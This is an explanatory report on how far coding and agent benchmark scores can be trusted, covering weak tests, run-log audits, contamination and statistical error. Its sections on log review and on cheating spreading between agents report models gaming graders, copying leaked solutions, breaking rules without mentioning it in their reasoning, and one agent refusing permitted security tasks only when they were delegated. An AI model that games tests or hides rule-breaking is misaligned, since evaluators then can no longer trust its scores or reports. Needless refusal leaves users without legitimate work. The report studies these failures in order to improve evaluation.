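These numbers depend on how strict the new tests are. In 53 of the 500 tasks, the first version of the SWE-ABS tests required irrelevant details of the developers' fix, and the researchers had to correct those tests by hand. In other cases, programmers would disagree about whether a rejected patch has a bug. One new test, for example, rejected 25 patches because they didn't convert a database password to text, which matters only if someone supplies a password that isn't text already. It seems safe to say that weak tests raised SWE-bench Verified scores by at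 least several points, but the 16.6-point drop for the leading system is less certain.

A harder benchmark doesn't necessarily have better tests. The SWE-ABS method lowered scores by an average of 14.6 points on SWE-bench Verified and 16.5 points on a sample from SWE-Bench Pro, a more difficult successor.

### Correct programs that fail

Re-grading passing patches can't find correct patches that the tests rejected. OpenAI looked at such patches in February 2026, when it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a specific implementation. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`,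 a name that appears nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch with any other name failed. In 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the task description didn't mention.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed, and it corresponds to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark. Even so, the flawed tests put a low limit on the score a model could reach without having seen the answers. OpenAI also dropped the benchmark because of contamination, since the models it tested could recall details of some tasks and fixes. The two problems reinforce each other because a test that requires unstated details rewards a model for having seen the answer. In one task, the tests required an unstated parameter called `edit_only`, and GPT-5.2's reasoning showed that it recalled the parameter from the project's release notes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, now labels the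 benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. The next day, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported a model-assisted audit of 100 random tasks. The audit found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. One test required a wrong answer because the project's developers had made a mistake in the "is not one of" operator and written tests to match.

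In May, the company Datacurve estimated both kinds of error. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, it took 30 random tasks, collected patches from ten model configurations, and used a model judge to decide which were correct. The SWE-Bench Pro graders had accepted 8.5% of the wrong patches and rejected 24% of the correct ones. These figures need independent confirmation because Datacurve promotes its own benchmark, DeepSWE, by comparison, reporting error rates of 0.3% and 1.1% for it. DeepSWE's design does address the known problems. According to Epoch AI, people wrote the 113 tasks from scratch, and each has a handwritten grader that checks the program's behavior rather than its implementation.

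OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. Human reviewers counted 249 broken tasks, and a process that relied mainly on AI agents counted 200. The reviewers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agent-based process. Models can therefore do much of this auditing, but they may miss many of the weak tests, which inflate scores.

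Scale AI, the company behind SWE-Bench Pro, published a repaired version with Reflection AI in October. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, report that they repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, together 66% of the original set. In 223 of these, the only change specific to the task was to grading files, often to stop the grader from running unrelated tests, so the 66% should not be read as the share of tasks that gave wrong results. The most common fault in the tasks themselves was a test for something the instructions never stated, which affected 141 tasks. Another 34 had insufficient tests.

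The benchmark's repair method is a good model for others. Engineers corrected instructions but didn't weaken tests to fit them. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' fix, then wrote a solution from the new instructions alone. The repair went into the benchmark only if that solution passed. On all 642 final tasks, the developers' patch passes and an empty patch fails.

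On the repaired benchmark, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 solves 99.4% of the tasks, failing only four, so many of the earlier failures were evidently not caused by the models. Such a high score also makes it hard to show that subagents help, because no harness could raise it by more than 0.6 points. Dan and colleagues saw a similar effect when they ran each of three models in three single-agent harnesses. The choice of harness changed the scores of the two strongest models by 0.9 and 1.7 points, and the weakest model's score by 7.5. They also selected 51 hard tasks, on which scores range from 52.9% to 98.0%, but even those don't separate the top four systems.

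### Patches that maintainers would merge

A patch can do what the issue asked and still be unacceptable to the project's maintainers. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, compared these two standards in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). (A PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a project.) METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written patches for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

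Maintainers can be inconsistent too, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a raw rate of 34% would become 50%. On average, the models' acceptance rates were 35 points below their test scores before this adjustment and 24 points below after it (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the model-written patches that pass the tests.

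Some rejected patches didn't solve the issue or broke other code, so the tests had missed an error. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Rejections of this second kind don't make the SWE-bench score wrong as a measure of working code, but they make it a poor estimate of how much work an agent can take over. METR doesn't call the gap a limit on what the models can do, since each had only one attempt and no feedback. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and later models may do better.

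The result also suggests that tests could miss a real benefit of a multi-agent system. If a subagent makes a patch shorter and clearer during review without changing how the code behaves, the test score stays the same, though a maintainer would notice the improvement.

### Many attempts against a weak test

A weak test helps a system that makes many attempts more than one that makes a single attempt. Suppose a system generates *n* candidate programs, runs them all against tests it can see, and submits the first one that passes. Each candidate has a chance *c* of being correct and a chance *w* of being wrong but passing anyway. If the candidates are independent and every correct one passes, then:

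measured success = 1 − (1 − c − w)ⁿ

true success = measured success × c / (c + w)

The second line follows because the system can't tell the passing candidates apart, so the one it submits is correct as often as passing candidates are in general. The table compares one attempt with eight on two invented tasks. The model can sometimes solve the first but never the second.

| Task | c | w | One attempt: measured (true) | Eight attempts: measured (true) | Measured gain (true gain) |
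| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sometimes solvable | 30% | 10% | 40% (30%) | 98% (74%) | 58 points (44 points) |
| Beyond the model | 0% | 5% | 5% (0%) | 34% (0%) | 29 points (0 points) |

On the first task, the extra attempts bring a large real improvement, but the measured improvement is about 14 points larger. On the second, the whole measured improvement is false, because more attempts only give the system more chances to find a wrong program that the test accepts. The second case is more worrying because developers hope that a more elaborate system will help on hard tasks. Real attempts by the same model often repeat the same mistake, which would lower both columns for eight attempts.

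The calculation assumes that the benchmark's grader misses the same errors as the tests the system used to choose its answer. This is certain if the grader uses those same tests and quite possible if the same developers wrote both. Stronger hidden tests would catch many of the wrong programs. ARC-AGI-2 has some of this protection, because an Agentica agent can check its rule against the example pairs but gets credit only for producing the right grid for a new input.

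Multi-agent systems often select answers this way without anyone calling it sampling. If an orchestrator asks five subagents for one fix each and keeps one that passes the tests, the formula applies with *n* = 5. A single agent with a REPL that revises its program until the tests pass also gets several tries, although its attempts aren't independent.

### Ranking systems with imperfect tests

Inexact scores can still be enough to compare systems. If a grader gives every system five undeserved points, their order stays the same. METR says its own results are no reason to stop using benchmarks to compare models.

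A system's measured score equals its true score, plus the share of tasks the grader wrongly passed, minus the share the grader wrongly failed. The measured difference between two systems is accurate if these errors have the same net effect on both scores. The better system still ranks first if its true lead is larger than any advantage the errors give the other system.

Evidence from SWE-bench Verified suggests that rankings are more reliable when the score differences between systems are large. The SWE-ABS study compared the original ranking of 30 systems with their rankings under stronger tests, using a correlation that equals 1 when two rankings agree completely. The correlation was 0.98 with the UTBoost tests and 0.82 with the much stricter SWE-ABS tests. Among the original top five, the SWE-ABS tests lowered scores by between 12.0 and 16.6 points. This 4.6-point spread was larger than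 the 2.4 points that had separated first place from fifth, and the leader fell to fifth while the runner-up moved to first.

Grading errors can also depend on how a system works. The old SWE-Bench Pro grader failed 44 runs by two models because the agents had edited files that the hidden tests also changed. In at least one of those tasks, every correct patch had to edit such a file, so the grader penalised agents for solving the task correctly.

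It is therefore a poor assumption that a grader makes equal errors on a team and a single agent. The team may make more attempts, use tests to choose among them and write longer answers, and each of these can change its share of undeserved passes. A 20-point lead over a baseline that works in much the same way would probably remain under better tests, but a three-point lead for a system that tries eight candidates might not. A developer can check for unequal errors by having reviewers grade a random sample of passes and failures from both systems without knowing which system produced each answer.

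## What run logs reveal about a score

A run log records the steps that led to the result a grader checks, including every message, tool call and tool output, along with the orchestrator's instructions to each subagent and the subagent's replies. Two systems that both score 78% can have very different logs. One may have failed only the hardest tasks, while the other may have failed easy tasks because of broken tools and passed a few others by finding the answers online.

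### How evaluators read logs

Nobody can read the full log of a large run. When the software company Quesma ran Terminal-Bench 2.1, four cooperating models processed 1.16 billion tokens. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes how evaluators deal with this. The team includes researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and METR.

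Evaluators begin by reading a sample of the logs. A random sample shows what is common, but they can find problems sooner by targeting runs with warning signs. A success in suspiciously few steps may be a shortcut, and a run that stopped at a token limit may point to a faulty tool. Evaluators then define categories for what they found and label some logs by hand, a process social scientists call coding. A language model can apply the same categories to the remaining logs. People check a sample of its decisions, including logs it did not flag, to find what it misses.

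In their main example, Dubois and colleagues investigated why models had scored unexpectedly low on Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles in which an agent must find a hidden string called a flag. Some low-scoring logs showed the agent declining key steps as too dangerous, which can't be distinguished from a lack of skill using the pass rate alone. A search for words such as "sorry" found a few refusals but missed others worded differently, so the researchers had a model sort whole logs into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal.

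Reading a sample of logs can easily miss rare events. If 1% of runs contain a shortcut, someone who reads 50 random logs has a 61% chance of seeing none. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* therefore recommends starting with a model reviewer that flags too much and letting people remove the false alarms. CAISI's reviewers became more reliable when they had each task's intended solution.

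The strongest way to test whether a shortcut or other suspected cause affected a score is to remove it, run the same tasks again and compare the scores. A log alone can show what an agent did, but not what it would have scored otherwise.

### Points that the tested skill did not earn

Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, break the problem into three links. The test exposes something it shouldn't, such as an answer; the agent uses it; and the grader gives credit for the result. A leaked answer that no agent opens does no harm to the score. A score can also mislead without any trick by the agent, as when one benchmark gave full marks to an empty submission. Where a comparison exists, the researchers measure the damage as a gap:

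G = score with the shortcut − score on the same task without it

Researchers used a model to audit 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. The share with misleading scores ranged from zero, in five groups of logs, to 67% of successful runs (331 of 494) on Frontier Science, a benchmark of research questions. In most of those 331 runs, the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. For five other benchmarks, the researchers had selected suspicious logs beforehand, so those rates don't describe the benchmarks as a whole.

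The model reviewer's mistakes were mostly missed cases. In 53 Frontier Science logs that people had labelled, 29 of its 31 flags were right, but it missed 9 of the 38 copied solutions. The size of the effect is less certain than its existence. Shao and colleagues report a gap of 0.447 on a scale from 0 to 1 and say it comes from a comparison with runs on the same tasks without the source. But logs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.850 and the rest averaged 0.403, a difference of exactly 0.447. If the reported gap compares those two groups, differences in question difficulty could explain part of it.

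The US government's audit found much lower rates. In December 2025, CAISI published a review of its own past logs, in which people had confirmed each successful case. On Cybench, GPT-5 had solved three puzzles with solutions it found online, and OpenAI's o3 had solved one. On 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks, o3 passed two after reading a newer version of the code. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five with patches that satisfied the tests without properly fixing the issue, enough to add about one percentage point to its score. The worst case was CVE-Bench, where several models produced the required effect on the target server without using the security hole under test. Several models got through the same few tasks, so the fault was mainly in those tasks.

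CAISI found many more attempts to cheat than successes. Every model it checked tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and none succeeded. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026) similarly reports that every model tried to break the rules in some runs of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* puts the figure for GPT-5.4 at 14.1% of runs. AISI's figures measure detected attempts, not score inflation, because AISI reviews logs for successful cheating before it publishes a score.

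*Every Model Cheats* (2026) summarizes several audits that fall between these extremes. One found that 16 of 464 successful Cybench runs (3.4%) relied on published solutions or tampered with tests. Another found that agents with web access could find the answers to about 3% of benchmark questions. DeepSWE's makers reported that 18% to 25% of the passes by Claude Opus models on SWE-Bench Pro drew on records of the project's later history.

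To test how far a grader could be manipulated, a group at the University of California, Berkeley built an agent that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified by interfering with the tests, according to *Every Model Cheats*. This shows that the benchmark was vulnerable, but not that any developer's score depended on the weakness. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) distinguishes vulnerability from actual cheating. Laguna's developers found that all four agent benchmarks they used were open to cheating. They repaired the benchmarks, searched their own logs, and found no significant cheating.

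The effect of log review on rankings depends on the benchmark. Reviewers for *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, checked all 2,912 runs on its leaderboard and set eight scores to zero. No model's average fell by more than 0.13 points, and no rank changed. The benchmark's design probably helped keep these changes small, since its grader runs offline on a separate system and holds the hidden inputs. On Terminal-Bench, Quesma reports that a 9-point penalty for gaming the tests lowers the score of one top-five system from 79% to about 70%. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) removed every Terminal-Bench 2 task that looked faulty from the logs. The third-placed system fell to seventh, and several others moved by three places or more.

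### Training exposure and hidden reasoning

A run log shows when an agent searched the web for the answer. If the model memorized the answer during training, the log usually has no record of that, so a reader has to look for indirect signs, such as an agent knowing a detail it was never told, as GPT-5.2 did with the `edit_only` parameter on SWE-bench Verified.

Run logs usually give only weak evidence of contamination, where a model has seen the tasks or their solutions in training. Researchers had found that models named the right file to edit more often on SWE-bench Verified than on other tasks, which could mean that they remembered the fixes. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026) points out that the gap could also come from differences in the projects and the length of the issues, or from human reviewers having chosen the Verified tasks partly for their clear descriptions.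 A better control uses other issues from the same projects, selected without looking at how the models did on them. The audit applied this and other checks to SWE-bench Verified and to the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which covers nine benchmark configurations. It found that many tasks were open to contamination but confirmed fewer actual cases.

Logs are also a poor guide to why a model did something. AISI found that models often broke a rule without mentioning it in their written reasoning. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 decides when to write out its reasoning and seldom did so for the action in question. AISI didn't have the full reasoning for GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Asking the models afterwards didn't make up for this, because they described their cheating as wrong less than half the time. Evaluators therefore have to judge mainly by actions, and AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds.

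### A team and a single agent on BrowseComp

A multi-agent system that runs more searches has more chances to find a leaked answer, so contamination could explain part of its lead over a single agent. The best direct evidence comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports BrowseComp scores for both kinds of system. In the multi-agent version, the orchestrator's only tool was the ability to start subagents, which searched the web and ran code.

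Anthropic corrected both scores in March 2026 after improving its method for detecting cheating. It flagged 11 unintended solutions among the 1,266 questions in the multi-agent run, and three in the best single-agent run that an earlier check had missed. The multi-agent count is higher, but the two may not be comparable, because the single-agent count leaves out anything the earlier check had already caught and Anthropic doesn't report how many tokens each system used. The system card doesn't include the logs, so outsiders can't recount. SWE-bench, by contrast, publishes the logs behind its leaderboard, and CAISI notes that users went back to them to measure the effect of a newly discovered loophole.

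Anthropic also treated the two runs differently. It blocked the leaks and reran the team's 11 questions, and the team still got eight right. Anthropic marked the single agent's three answers wrong without a rerun. The last row of the table applies this stricter rule to both runs.

| Treatment of flagged answers | Single agent | Multi-agent system | Lead (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original scores | 83.97% | 86.81% | 2.84 |
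| Anthropic's correction | 83.73% | 86.57% | 2.84 |
| All flagged answers marked wrong | 83.73% | 85.94% | 2.21 |

Even under the stricter rule, the team keeps more than three quarters of its lead, so the leaks Anthropic detected don't explain most of it. The rerun also shows that an agent that found a leaked answer could often have solved the question without it, so marking all such answers wrong makes a system look worse than it is.

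### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tests whether working in a team makes an agent more likely to cheat, which the BrowseComp counts can't show. Reward hacking means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading. The paper reports 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent had to solve a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong value, so correct code failed that test. The instructions forbade writing code to get around it. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

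Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams of 4 or 16, with a shared file that listed each teammate's code from the previous round and labelled it accepted or rejected. Among agents whose file included an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those whose file held only honest work.

Those teams ran freely, so cheats may have appeared mainly on problems where cheating was easy, which would exaggerate the difference. Vaid ruled this out in other experiments by planting the file and changing one thing at a time. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the model used in most of the experiments, 44% of agents cheated when the file held no accepted cheat and 96% cheated when it held one. The rate rose from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra.

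Vaid traced the difference between Luna's 44% starting rate and the 7% rate for lone agents to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When lone agents got the same sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. When team agents had an empty file and no such sentence, only 4 of 68 did. The higher rate therefore came from information about how the work would be judged and what had already passed, and being in a team was not enough by itself to produce it.

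Rejecting a cheat did not always stop other agents from cheating after they read it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then read the code still cheated. Even when labelled as rejected, the code showed them a way to pass the test. Vaid also built networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. In these networks, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

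A faulty test can inflate a team's benchmark score more than a single agent's. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's tasks have a test that only cheating can pass. A single agent that cheats on 7% of those tasks gains about 0.35 points, while a team that cheats on 94% of them gains 4.7, so cheating alone puts the team more than four points ahead. This gap is close to a worst case, because someone in the team has to cheat first and the others have to learn that it worked. Most benchmarks don't reveal the official grade during a run, but an orchestrator that runs visible tests and passes the successful code to its subagents would send a similar signal.

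The risk also varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when it could see an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents in the study were copies of one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they don't give the rate for a typical commercial team.

Starting each task clean should stop most cheating from carrying over. After seeing an accepted cheat, 70% of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%. Warnings from honest agents also worked well if they came early. When an unlabelled file contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Once the file had labelled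 the cheat as accepted, 82% still cheated after a warning.

### Coordination failures and the MAST taxonomy

Logs can also explain why a multi-agent system lost points it should have won. The best-known attempt to classify such losses is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), from *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025). The researchers studied seven multi-agent frameworks and built the categories from a close reading of 150 logs with expert annotators. MAST has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: system design, misalignment between agents, and checking of the finished work. Examples include disobeying the task instructions, ignoring another agent's input, and failing to ask for clarification. The researchers later published more than 1,600 labelled logs.

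To test whether the categories were clear, the researchers compared the labels of different annotators using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Cemri and colleagues report 0.88. If two annotators would agree half the time by chance, 0.88 means they actually agreed 94% of the time, which is very good for judgements about long, messy conversations.

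High agreement means that trained readers apply the labels in the same way, but it doesn't show that the labelled fault caused the failure or that fixing it would raise the score. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that in an earlier version of the study, about 42% of the failures concerned specification and design, 37% misalignment between agents, and 21% checking. Only misalignment between agents clearly requires more than one agent, since a single agent can also disobey its instructions or skip a check. Measuring the effect of using several agents would require a comparison with single-agent logs from the same tasks.

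MAST's categories also reflect the systems that the researchers studied, in which the agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) looked at agents that represent different people and hold private information. Some of these agents' failures have no equivalent in MAST, such as never discovering that another agent has the ability a task requires.

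Some failures are simply formatting errors. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, in which a model first chooses a team of agents and lists them in a set format. With a small model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, formatting errors accounted for 53% of the failures on the MMLU-Pro knowledge test and 57% on the MATH test. In these cases, the system never produced a final answer. Someone who saw only the low score might conclude that discussion between agents had led to wrong answers. A better output parser might have recovered many of the lost points, and a stronger model would probably have made fewer formatting errors.

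### Three tasks that a model refused only in a team

Quesma's Terminal-Bench run shows that a log can be useful but is easy to overinterpret. Claude Fable 5 acted as orchestrator and could not edit files. It delegated most of the work to Claude Opus 5, with Sonnet 5 as an optional reviewer and Haiku 4.5 to gather information. The system attempted each of 89 tasks five times and solved 78.0%, placing seventh on the leaderboard. The run cost $1,178.

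Three security tasks failed in all 15 attempts. The logs showed that Opus 5 never started them because each delegated request was refused, apparently by a safety filter. When Quesma gave Opus 5 the same tasks directly, without an orchestrator, the model succeeded in all six attempts, a difference too large to be luck. Quesma estimates that credit for these tasks would raise the system's score to 80.5% and move it to third place, but full credit for all 15 attempts would raise the score to about 81.4%.

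This control rerun is good evidence that the delegated setup caused the refusals, but it doesn't show which part of the setup did, as Quesma's author acknowledges. Opus 4.8 behaved the same way in a delegated test, so the refusals didn't happen because the newer model is more cautious. The author suspects that a short request from another agent, without the original context, looks more suspicious than the full task. One could check this by sending the orchestrator's exact message to Opus 5 as an ordinary user request, and by having the orchestrator forward the original task word for word.

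Quesma's other conclusions have no such control. Runs in which the orchestrator called the reviewer succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 43% for the rest, and Quesma argues that compulsory review could have made first place attainable. But the orchestrator called the reviewer when it judged the work finished, so the reviewed runs were already more likely to succeed. The unreviewed runs probably also include the refused tasks, which left nothing to review.

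The number of delegations raises the same difficulty. Runs with three to five delegations succeeded 90% of the time, while runs with six or more succeeded only 50% of the time and cost nearly four times as much. Quesma recommends a cap because it thinks the orchestrator was repeating itself. But an orchestrator will delegate more often when a task is going badly, and a cap might only make it give up sooner. To find out whether compulsory review or a cap helps, Quesma would have to rerun the benchmark, applying each measure to a random half of the attempts.

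## Repeated runs, error bars and paired tests

If Quesma reran its unchanged system on Terminal-Bench, the score would probably differ slightly from 78.0%. Scores on almost every agent benchmark vary this way between runs, so a gain from subagents or code execution is convincing only if it is larger than that variation.

### Why identical systems get different scores

A model normally picks each token at random from the likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always pick the most likely token. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran SWE-bench Verified ten times with each of 12 setups, which combined three models, two harnesses and two temperatures. Each setup's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points.

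Setting the temperature to zero didn't make the runs repeatable, because rounding differences in the servers' arithmetic can still change a token. In one pair of runs at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then worded its next step differently. One run searched a single file and put the fix in the wrong place, while the other searched the whole directory and solved the task.

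An average score can stay stable while results on individual tasks change substantially. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web development agents, 113 of 980 tasks (11.5%) switched between pass and fail across two identical runs at temperature zero. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on business software, one agent scored 0.80 on its first run of a task and 0.10 on its third.

Model judges also add randomness, though perhaps less than the agents do. In *AgentLens* (2026), 16 of 32 test cases passed in some of five identical runs of a coding agent and failed in others. Task completion accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the overall score. Few pipelines seem to account for all of these sources of randomness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical evaluations are 40% to 60%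 too small.

The choice of tasks matters too. A different set of 120 puzzles, drawn from the same source, would give a different average even for a system that always gave the same answers. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates this effect from randomness in the answers:

total variance = variance from the choice of tasks + variance from the model's answers

Repeating the same tasks reduces only the second term, which is enough if the claim concerns only those tasks. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, calls accuracy on a fixed set of tasks "benchmark accuracy" and distinguishes it from "generalized accuracy", the expected score on all similar questions. A claim that subagents improve reasoning is about generalized accuracy, so its error bars have to include the uncertainty from the choice of tasks. Wang criticizes the original Terminal-Bench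 paper for error bars that covered only the differences between runs.

### Memory limits and timeouts

The computers that run a test can also change the score. In *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same Claude model and harness under six resource settings. The model scored 6 points higher with no resource limits than under the strictest setting, which stopped any task that exceeded its recommended memory, even briefly.

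The score rose partly because fewer tasks crashed. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% of tasks under the strictest limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, but the score barely changed, because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. When the limits were removed, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the score rose by almost 4, because the extra memory helped the agent solve tasks, for example by letting it install large software packages. On SWE-bench, which needs less memory, a fivefold increase in memory raised the score by only 1.54 points.

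Anthropic recommends scepticism about any lead of less than 3 points unless the developers have documented and matched the two setups. It also noticed that scores varied with the time of day, probably because the model servers were slower at busy times, but it didn't measure this effect.

Memory and time limits could easily favour one side in a comparison between a team and a single agent. Five subagents running programs at once may exceed a memory limit that one agent never reaches, while a time limit favours a team that works in parallel. Repeated runs on the same servers won't reveal either bias, because it affects every run. Evaluators can reduce the problem by alternating runs of the two systems on the same machines and reporting how many tasks ended in a crash or timeout.

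### Standard errors and paired comparisons

The *standard error* measures how far a score typically falls from the average that the system would get over all tasks of the same kind. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula for *n* independent pass-or-fail tasks and a success rate *p*:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A *95% confidence interval* runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it. If evaluators repeated the test many times with new tasks each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average.

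Symbolica's headline result for its REPL agent, Agentica, was a rise from 79.03% to 85.28% on 120 tasks with Opus 4.6. If each task counts as an independent pass or fail, the standard errors are 3.7 points for the baseline and 3.2 for Agentica. The simplest way to compare the two systems is to combine these:

unpaired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B²)

This gives a standard error of 4.9 points, so the 95% interval for the gain is 6.25 ± 9.7, or −3.4 to 15.9 points. The interval includes zero, so by this calculation the whole gain could be luck.

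But the unpaired formula treats the systems as if they had taken different tests. They actually worked on the same puzzles, and a puzzle that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. A *paired comparison* subtracts one system's result from the other's on each task, which removes much of this shared difficulty. If *r* is the correlation between the two sets of results, then:

paired SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × r × SE_A × SE_B)

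With a correlation of 0.6, the interval narrows to about ±6.2 points and just excludes zero. The table shows roughly how many tasks would have different outcomes in each case.

| Correlation between the systems | Tasks only Agentica solves | Tasks only the baseline solves | 95% interval for the gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | about 21 | about 14 | −3.4 to 15.9 points |
| 0.6 | about 11 | about 4 | 0.1 to 12.4 points |

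Determining which interval applies requires per-task results, which Symbolica's announcement doesn't include. Wang's rule of thumb, based on many pairs of models, is that the paired standard error of a difference is usually close to the standard error of one score. For Agentica, that gives a margin of between ±6.3 and ±7.3 points, so the interval around the difference just includes zero.

Even the favourable case is weaker than it looks, because the 1.96 rule is only a rough approximation when two systems differ on about 15 tasks. In an exact test, the probability that a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 is 12%. Partial credit on tasks with several test inputs probably makes the true interval slightly narrower. The Opus 4.6 gain is plausible, but this one run does not establish it.

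The 21.4-point gain for Opus 4.5 is much larger than even the unpaired margin of error of ±12.0 points, so chance is a poor explanation for it. The evidence about subagents is much weaker. With GPT-5.2, Agentica scored 1.9 points higher than the rival REPL harness without subagents, but the unpaired margin of error is ±11.7 points, so the result is consistent with either a useful benefit from subagents or a loss of several points.

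All of these calculations assume that tasks are independent. Miller found that on a reading test with many questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. SWE-bench has a similar structure, since many of its issues come from the same project. Calculating the standard error from whole groups of related tasks corrects for this.

### Several attempts at a task

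The number of attempts matters as much as the number of tasks. If each independent attempt has a 60% chance of success, pass@3 (at least one success in three attempts) is 93.6% and pass^3 (success in all three) is 21.6%.

In practice, evaluators run each task *m* times, count the successes *c*, and average these estimates over all tasks:

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

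C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Calculating pass@k from the average success rate alone can give a badly wrong result. In the study by Bjarnason and colleagues, the coding model Devstral 2 solved an average of 63.5% of tasks per attempt in one harness. If every task had been equally hard, pass@5 would have been 99% and pass^5 would have been 10%. The measured values were 76.2% and 49.1%, because the model solved some tasks almost every time and others almost never.

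A system can also make several attempts internally and submit one answer. Developers then report its score as pass@1, which makes it look comparable to the score of an agent that tried once. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) compare the two setups on Terminal-Bench 2.1 in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*. A simple agent averaged 67.6% across three models with one attempt. The same agent reached 82.0% with five attempts and the benchmark's own tests to choose among them. The 82.0% is really a pass@5 score, because the system can submit any attempt that the grader would accept.

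When the model had to choose among its five attempts without the tests, the gain was much smaller, from 68.2% to 72.3%. This improvement is legitimate because a user could get it too. But a single agent can also make five attempts, so a team that does so internally should be compared with a single agent that has the same number of attempts and the same information for choosing among them.

Taking the best of several runs can improve an agent's results but can be an unreliable way to rank agents. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts flight delays. They measured quality by AUC, the chance that the program ranks a late flight above an on-time one. Identical runs typically varied by 0.0107, more than the 0.0095 spread between the pairings' averages.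 Choosing the best of three attempts, after rejecting any that broke the data rules, raised the typical result on hidden flights by 0.0081. But when they compared pairings using three runs of each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time.

### Choosing a harness on the test set

Developers usually try many versions of a harness before they publish a score. Suppose a team tests 20 versions on 120 tasks, and each version has a true success rate of 60%. If their errors are independent, the highest-scoring version will score about 68% on average, even though it is no better than the others. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, because the versions share the same tasks and model, the highest score will still average about 65%. *Winning by Peeking* (2026) found that shared errors also matter in a different problem, automated machine learning. The bias from choosing on the test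 set grew with the number of candidates, but it was about a fifth of what a simple formula predicted.

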